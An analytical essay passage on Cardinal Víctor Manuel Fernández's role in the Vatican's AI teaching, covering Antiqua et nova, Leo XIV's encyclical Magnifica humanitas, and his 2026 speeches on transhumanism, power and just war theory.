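The practical guidance depends much less on whether machines think. The departments say that only human beings can be morally responsible, so people must answer for decisions made with AI at every stage, including the users who act on its results. They admit that holding people responsible becomes harder as systems learn more independently and people lose the ability to follow or control what the systems do. On work, they want AI to assist human judgement, not replace it, and they warn that current uses can deskill workers, put them under automated surveillance and enrich a few people at the expense of many. They repeat Francis's call to ban the use of weapons that choose and strike targets without human intervention. They say the fear that AI could threaten humanity's survival deserves serious attention, but they consider misuse by malicious people the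 more pressing danger. Several of these warnings draw on Francis's criticism of the technocratic paradigm.

### Reception in the Church

The Dicastery's notes in recent decades have often corrected doctrinal errors or practices contrary to the faith. *AI and the Vatican*, a commentary on the note about AI, points out that this note had a different purpose. Tornielli (2025), in *AI*, an article for the Vatican newspaper, took the main lesson to be that AI is a tool that cannot think and that its name misleads people. He restated the departments' strong claim but left out the argument for it.

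Pope Leo XIV has treated the note mainly as the doctrinal office's work. In *Address of Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Plenary Assembly* (2026), he listed it among the office's main documents of the previous two years and said the office had prepared it "in collaboration with" Tighe's department, Culture and Education. But he was thanking the doctrinal office's own members, and he might well have given Tighe's department the main credit if he had been speaking to its members.

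### From the note to the encyclical

Two more Vatican texts on technology followed in the first half of 2026. On 4 March the International Theological Commission published *Quo vadis, humanitas?*, a study of what technological change could mean for humanity's future. Fernández presides over the commission, but The Pillar's *‘Quo vadis, humanitas?’* says that its secretary-general, Piero Coda, leads it. LifeSiteNews' *Pope Leo endorses Francis' error of 'infinite dignity' in new Vatican document* (2026) says the study repeats the idea of infinite human dignity, which the site associates with Francis and Fernández. This is weak evidence of Fernández's influence, because John Paul II had used the idea in 1980, as Fernández pointed out in his preface to *Dignitas infinita*.

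*Magnifica humanitas*, Leo's first encyclical, is a much weightier text. He signed it on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican published it ten days later. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) summarises its main warning, that the AI race could become a new Tower of Babel that concentrates power, weakens truth and reduces people to data. Leo keeps the note's view of machines, writing that AI systems "do not understand what they produce" because they lack the emotional, relational and spiritual perspective through which people grow in wisdom.

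The Dicastery's part in the encyclical is hard to establish. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) reports that Fernández spoke about the document at its launch. Ten days earlier, he had said that his office would need to focus for a while on its reception. O’Connell (2026), in *Pope Leo will publish first encyclical, ‘Magnifica Humanitas’*, says the Dicastery "always has an important say in the writing of encyclicals", but this is a general statement about procedure. O’Connell thought Cardinal Michael Czerny, then head of the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, had done more on this one, writing that he "seems" to have had a key role, as he had with *Laudato si'*.

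InfoVaticana's *Leo XIV prepares an encyclical on AI reviewed by Tucho* repeats a LifeSiteNews report that Fernández was assigned to coordinate the document's review and preparation with other departments and experts. That would be a normal job for a prefect of doctrine, but it does not fit well with later accounts of how closely Leo guarded the text. According to National Catholic Register, even many bishops who were supposed to receive advance copies got only summaries. In *Infighting in the Roman Curia?*, the Catholic commentator pflawler sees abundant evidence that the draft did not circulate among the Curia's offices. He was discussing the Vatican journalist Andrea Gagliarducci, who called the encyclical "a document by experts" and not a collegial work of the Curia.

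Both accounts could be partly right. Fernández may have read the draft with a few experts while most of the Curia never saw it. But no official source has confirmed the report that he directed a wide review, and later information makes it less likely.

Leo gave the continuing work on AI to a larger group, a joint commission he approved on 12 May. Its members come from four departments, including Fernández's, and three pontifical academies. They exchange information about their AI projects and the Vatican's own rules for using the technology. Catholic World Report says the head of each institution sends a representative and the pope can move the coordination to a different institution after a year. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Pope Leo XIV* (2026) explains that this dicastery coordinates the commission first. Its new prefect, Alessandra Smerilli, has handed the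 coordination to Czerny, her predecessor.

Fernández's office therefore has one of the commission's seven seats and does not run it. The office also had no other major text on AI under way that spring. Fernández said in May that the only major document in preparation was the one on handing on the faith, according to National Catholic Register's *Vatican Is Preparing Document on the ‘Transmission of the Faith’*. That document, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Venite ad me* (2026), appeared in October and covered digital technologies in one section of a chapter on cultural change.

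### What the signature proves

Fernández signed *Antiqua et nova* and is answerable for it as his department's teaching, but he is unlikely to have written it alone, given how the Dicastery works. The theologian Maurizio Gronchi told Catholic News Agency (2025) that the Dicastery's work has historically been "collegial", with contributions from internal consultants and outside experts. Fernández described much the same process for *Venite ad me*, in which bishops raised the problem on ad limina visits, the Dicastery's members discussed it at a regular meeting, and the office consulted experts and prepared a first draft.

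*Antiqua et nova* may have begun in a similar way, since Tighe also mentioned bishops' questions, but its drafting is much less documented than that of *Dignitas infinita*. The declaration opens with Fernández's history of the drafts and ends with the date the members approved it. The note has no such history, and its closing formula mentions only the audience with Francis. Francis's approval is weak evidence of who wrote the text, given the habit of delegating that Infovaticana identified in Fernández's book.

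Paragraph 15 of the note quotes the broad definition of "rational" from *Dignitas infinita* to support the claim that intelligence involves the whole person. This suggests that the doctrinal office contributed to the central argument, or at least that the drafters relied on its earlier work. But the definition comes from the opening part of the declaration, which already existed in some form before Fernández arrived, so it may not be his. The note also quotes Bonaventure, his favourite theologian, twice on creation, but Bonaventure is a standard authority and the drafters used Aquinas far more. There are no known matches between the note and Fernández's old articles like the ones Pakaluk found in *Amoris laetitia*.

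Fernández's signature is better evidence that he agreed with the text, because a prefect who disliked it could have asked for changes or refused to sign.

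## What Fernández himself has said about AI

Fernández signed *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican's note on AI, in January 2025, but he seems to have said very little about the subject in his own name until the following year. The Vatican's *Some texts by Card. Victor Manuel Fernández* lists seventeen of his speeches, homilies and articles from November 2023 to May 2026. Judging by the titles, only the latest, his address at the launch of *Magnifica humanitas*, concerns AI. On 28 January 2025, the day *Antiqua et nova* came out, he was in Rio de Janeiro lecturing to Brazil's bishops on the kerygma, the core of the Christian message. The list is only a selection, with no interviews, and it omits a relevant meditation from January 2026, so he may well have made passing remarks about AI before 2026.

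Fernández's main statements on AI come from three occasions in 2026. At two of them he presented Leo XIV's encyclical, so much of what he said is the pope's teaching in the pope's words. He presumably agrees with it, but a cardinal would be unlikely to voice disagreement at an encyclical's launch.

### The limits of the mind

On 27 January 2026 Fernández opened the Dicastery's plenary session, a meeting of its members, with a meditation called *Do Not Ask the Light, but the Fire*. His theme was intellectual humility. He did not mention AI, but he said that only God can take in the whole of reality in every aspect, and that no human mind can do so "even with the help of the most powerful technologies imaginable".

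He reasoned that people can think about anything, including God, without knowing it completely. Because everything is connected, he argued, someone would have to understand the whole world to fully understand even a small part of it. Nobody can do that, so nobody fully understands a person, a historical moment or a truth. He concluded that people should pray for God's light and listen to others, especially those on the margins, who see things differently.

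Fernández thought this humility more necessary as science and technology advance. He blamed overconfidence for both world wars and for atrocities from the Inquisition to the Holocaust and the killings in Gaza. He also warned his own colleagues that people who can write authoritative documents and condemn errors run a greater risk of narrowness. He was equally critical of bloggers who condemn others "as if speaking ex cathedra" (with a pope's full authority).

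We learn little about AI from this. If complete knowledge of anything requires knowledge of everything, an AI model cannot have it either, however capable it is. But a doctor can cure an infection without complete knowledge of it, and Fernández did not deny that technology can teach people a great deal. His point is more useful as a warning to users, who may forget how much a fluent answer leaves out, though he did not apply it that way.

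### Limits, love and grace

Fernández spoke more directly about the technological future in *Address by His Eminence Card. Victor Manuel Fernández*, his speech at the encyclical's launch on 25 May 2026. He pointed out that the encyclical's subtitle reads "in the age of artificial intelligence", not "on artificial intelligence". He discussed only paragraphs 118 to 130, which he called the "most theological", so he said almost nothing about AI systems themselves.

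He spoke instead about transhumanism and posthumanism. Transhumanists think people should use technology to overcome human limits such as illness, ageing and death. Fernández uses "posthumanism" for a family of views whose stronger forms expect or want something else to replace humanity.

Most of his case against transhumanism is Leo's, with some additions of his own:

1. Transhumanism makes "the overcoming of every limit" the ultimate ideal. This description is Fernández's.
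2. People mature through their limits. Leo says that being limited leaves room for compassion, concern for other people's needs, generosity and the worship of God.
3. Ending pain entirely would in the end mean extinguishing love. This is also Leo's claim, and Fernández adds the reason, that "those who love always suffer".
4. So people who gave all this up in order to escape every limit would, in Leo's view, no longer be human.
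5. The wish to go beyond ourselves is genuine, but grace is what truly fulfils it.

In Catholic teaching, grace is a share in God's own life, which he gives freely and nobody can earn or produce. Fernández, following Pope Leo, described it as a transformation that takes people beyond their natural capacities while they go on living "within the limits of this world". He quoted Pope Francis's line that people become fully human when they let God lead them beyond themselves. His own example was Francis of Assisi, the rich merchant's son who gave up everything to live among the poor. Fernández thought grace had changed him far more than algorithms and technology could change anyone.

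Fernández has charged that a "false mysticism" lies behind the transhumanist idea of progress. Christians call faith, hope and charity the theological virtues because they come from God and lead to him. Fernández said that the hyper-technological worldview has a substitute for each. Total trust in technology replaces faith, and hope shrinks to waiting for a new product to relieve boredom. People forget love because they prefer things, and they stop noticing one another. He calls this mysticism because it promises a higher life, and false because it leaves people as empty as before.

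His evidence for the emptiness is the familiar experience of enjoying a new device and then tiring of it. That is a fair criticism of consumerism, but transhumanists mostly want longer and healthier lives, and people cured of a serious illness do not usually tire of being well within a month. His claim that technology cannot fill "the infinite space of our hearts" depends on faith, which he acknowledged with the words "As believers, we are certain". A Christian could also accept all he said about grace and still want to slow ageing, since God could give grace to someone aged 150.

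Fernández argued against the posthumanists with Leo's examples of humanity at its best, which include Beethoven's Ninth Symphony, the Red Cross, Marie Curie and Nelson Mandela's choice of forgiveness. A posthumanist could admire all of these and still expect something better to come next. Fernández mentioned only briefly that every human being has infinite dignity. This is the better argument because, if it is true, people do not have to outperform a successor to deserve their place.

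He also said that the human person has a spiritual dimension, created directly by God, that no technological system can reproduce. This is narrower than the claim in *Antiqua et nova* that machines cannot think, since a machine might reason very well without having a soul.

### Where a painful disease fits

In the same speech, Fernández said that gratitude for the medical care new technologies offer is "beyond question", so he would certainly welcome a permanent cure for trigeminal neuralgia, which causes attacks of severe facial pain. He also said that a limit is "not always" a flaw to correct, which implies that it sometimes is, but he did not say how to tell which limits to correct.

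He might separate treatment from enhancement, so that doctors may restore normal health but not go beyond it. This distinction is hard to maintain, because a vaccine gives people a resistance they did not have naturally, and a drug that slowed ageing would also prevent many ordinary diseases.

His words fit better with a distinction between removing particular limits and making the removal of every limit the ideal. On that reading, doctors could cure neuralgia and then Alzheimer's disease without going against anything he said. But he would then be criticising an attitude, and would have given no reason to refuse any particular treatment.

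A third distinction, between physical pain and grief, would help him more, though he does not make it. The pain of neuralgia comes from a nerve and has nothing to do with love, but a parent who felt nothing when a child died would seem not to have loved the child. Curing neuralgia therefore leaves love intact, while a drug that made grief impossible might damage it. This distinction would explain why he can welcome medicine and still agree with Leo about pain and love.

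### What transhumanists could reply

Transhumanists had answers to this kind of argument long before the encyclical. The most direct comes from the British philosopher David Pearce, who proposed in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) that people use biotechnology to abolish suffering. He wanted "gradients of bliss", in which people would still feel better or worse as events went well or badly, but would never drop into misery. On this view, a bereaved parent would feel much worse than the day before, and the change would still reflect how much the child had mattered. The proposal would also address Fernández's complaint about emptiness, because Pearce wanted to raise the mood to which people return after novelty wears off.

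The Transhumanist Declaration, in the version that the organisation Humanity+ adopted in 2009, has a more modest aim than the movement Fernández describes, which wants to remove every limit. The declaration refers to overcoming "involuntary suffering", so people who wanted to keep their capacity for grief could keep it.

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord offered a more general challenge in *The Reversal Test* (2006). They asked people who think reducing something would be bad whether increasing it would be good. If not, those people should explain why the present amount happens to be about right. Hardly anyone would want more disease to produce more compassion. This is a serious problem for anyone who defends limits as they stand, but Fernández is happy for medicine to reduce them and denies only that the ideal number of limits is zero.

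Pearce's reply is harder for Fernández to answer. It depends on whether someone could really grieve while feeling quite well overall. Many people would say no, and on that point Leo and Fernández have the more plausible view of love. But this shows only that love requires the capacity for grief, not that it requires ageing, disease or a poor memory, and most of what transhumanists want concerns limits of that sort. Fernández's argument is therefore fairly strong against abolishing all suffering but weak against the rest of the transhumanist programme.

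### Complementation and power

Fernández returned to the encyclical on 30 September 2026, in a lecture at Comillas Pontifical University in Madrid. Two press reports quote different parts of it. El Pregonero's *Cardenal Fernández* (2026) reprints a friendly account from Vatican News. InfoVaticana's *Fernández diserta en Madrid sobre Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) mentions the many empty seats in its headline, but also quotes his most concrete remark about AI policy.

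Fernández repeated much of the May speech and tied it more closely to AI, saying that advances in the technology had given new strength to forms of posthumanism that propose replacing humanity. His alternative was "complementation", in which people benefit from AI but human worth comes before any technology. Everything would serve dignity, the common good, fraternity and what he called integral development, which in Catholic usage means the good of the whole person and of every person.

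This sets an order of priority but offers little else. A hospital that used AI to read scans would presumably meet the standard if its doctors then had more time for patients, but not if it dismissed the doctors and hurried the patients through. The idea of complementation does little to settle most disputes about AI, because people on all sides say they are serving the common good.

Fernández spoke more pointedly about power, which he called another key to the structure of the encyclical. He said that some parts of the population have more access to technological progress and are gaining "an impressive power" from it, and he asked who could limit that power. That question is harder than whether AI is good or bad, because the people best placed to control the technology may gain the most from it.

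Only InfoVaticana reports his partial answer. He wanted clear responsibilities and called for "prudence, rigorous controls and even slowing down" for certain AI developments. He said that slowing down means preventing technical progress from pushing ahead regardless of ethics, not opposing technology. He was explaining the encyclical, so the call may be Leo's as much as his own, but he evidently chose to repeat it. He does not name the developments he would slow, or the body that would slow them, in either report.

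He also worried about the poor, who he said are more exposed to the risks of economic and technological change because they often "count for nothing". He asked Catholics to act as "humble sentinels", watching how new developments affect the lives of those at the bottom. He ended by citing *Quo vadis, humanitas?*, in which the International Theological Commission says that unstoppable technological development mostly favours people who already have a lot of power.

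### Paragraph 192 and just war

Fernández described the encyclical's statement that just war theory "is now outdated" as "a great novelty". The theory sets moral conditions for going to war, such as a just cause, a legitimate authority, proportionate force and the failure of every alternative. Leo's reason, in paragraph 192, is that people have too often used it to justify any kind of war, though he keeps the right to self-defence "in the strictest sense".

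America (2026) said the sentence had attracted "inordinate attention". The American politicians JD Vance and Mike Johnson had already cited just war theory in response to Leo's earlier remarks on war. Word on Fire's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* accused Leo of departing from almost two thousand years of Church history. It also described his position as ironic, since he belongs to the Augustinian order and Saint Augustine founded the theory.

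In Madrid, Fernández said the sentence rules out the loose sense of self-defence that people use to justify "preventive wars" full of "collateral damage". This fairly narrow reading makes the paragraph easier to accept, but it weakens the case for calling the theory outdated. A traditional theorist would reply that many such wars already fail the theory's own conditions, so the remedy is to apply them honestly. And anyone who permits self-defence only in the strictest sense needs conditions to decide what counts, which will probably look a lot like the old ones.

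Fernández may also have overstated how new the point is. Leo says he is "reaffirming" it, and Francis had expressed strong doubts about just war in his 2020 encyclical *Fratelli tutti*.

### The risks he leaves out

The dangers Fernández has discussed in his own name are the replacement of humanity, the concentration of power, war and the neglect of the poor. His remarks on war relate only loosely to AI, because he spoke about war in general and neither report from Madrid quotes him on autonomous weapons.

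In the January and May texts, he did not discuss the danger that people could lose control of AI systems, any particular law, or alignment, the technical work of getting such systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The reports from Madrid quote nothing from him on these subjects, but they do not give the whole lecture. These omissions are weak evidence of his opinions, since in May he had chosen to speak on thirteen theological paragraphs. *Antiqua et nova*, which he signed, does cover the loss of human control and the fear that AI could threaten humanity's survival.
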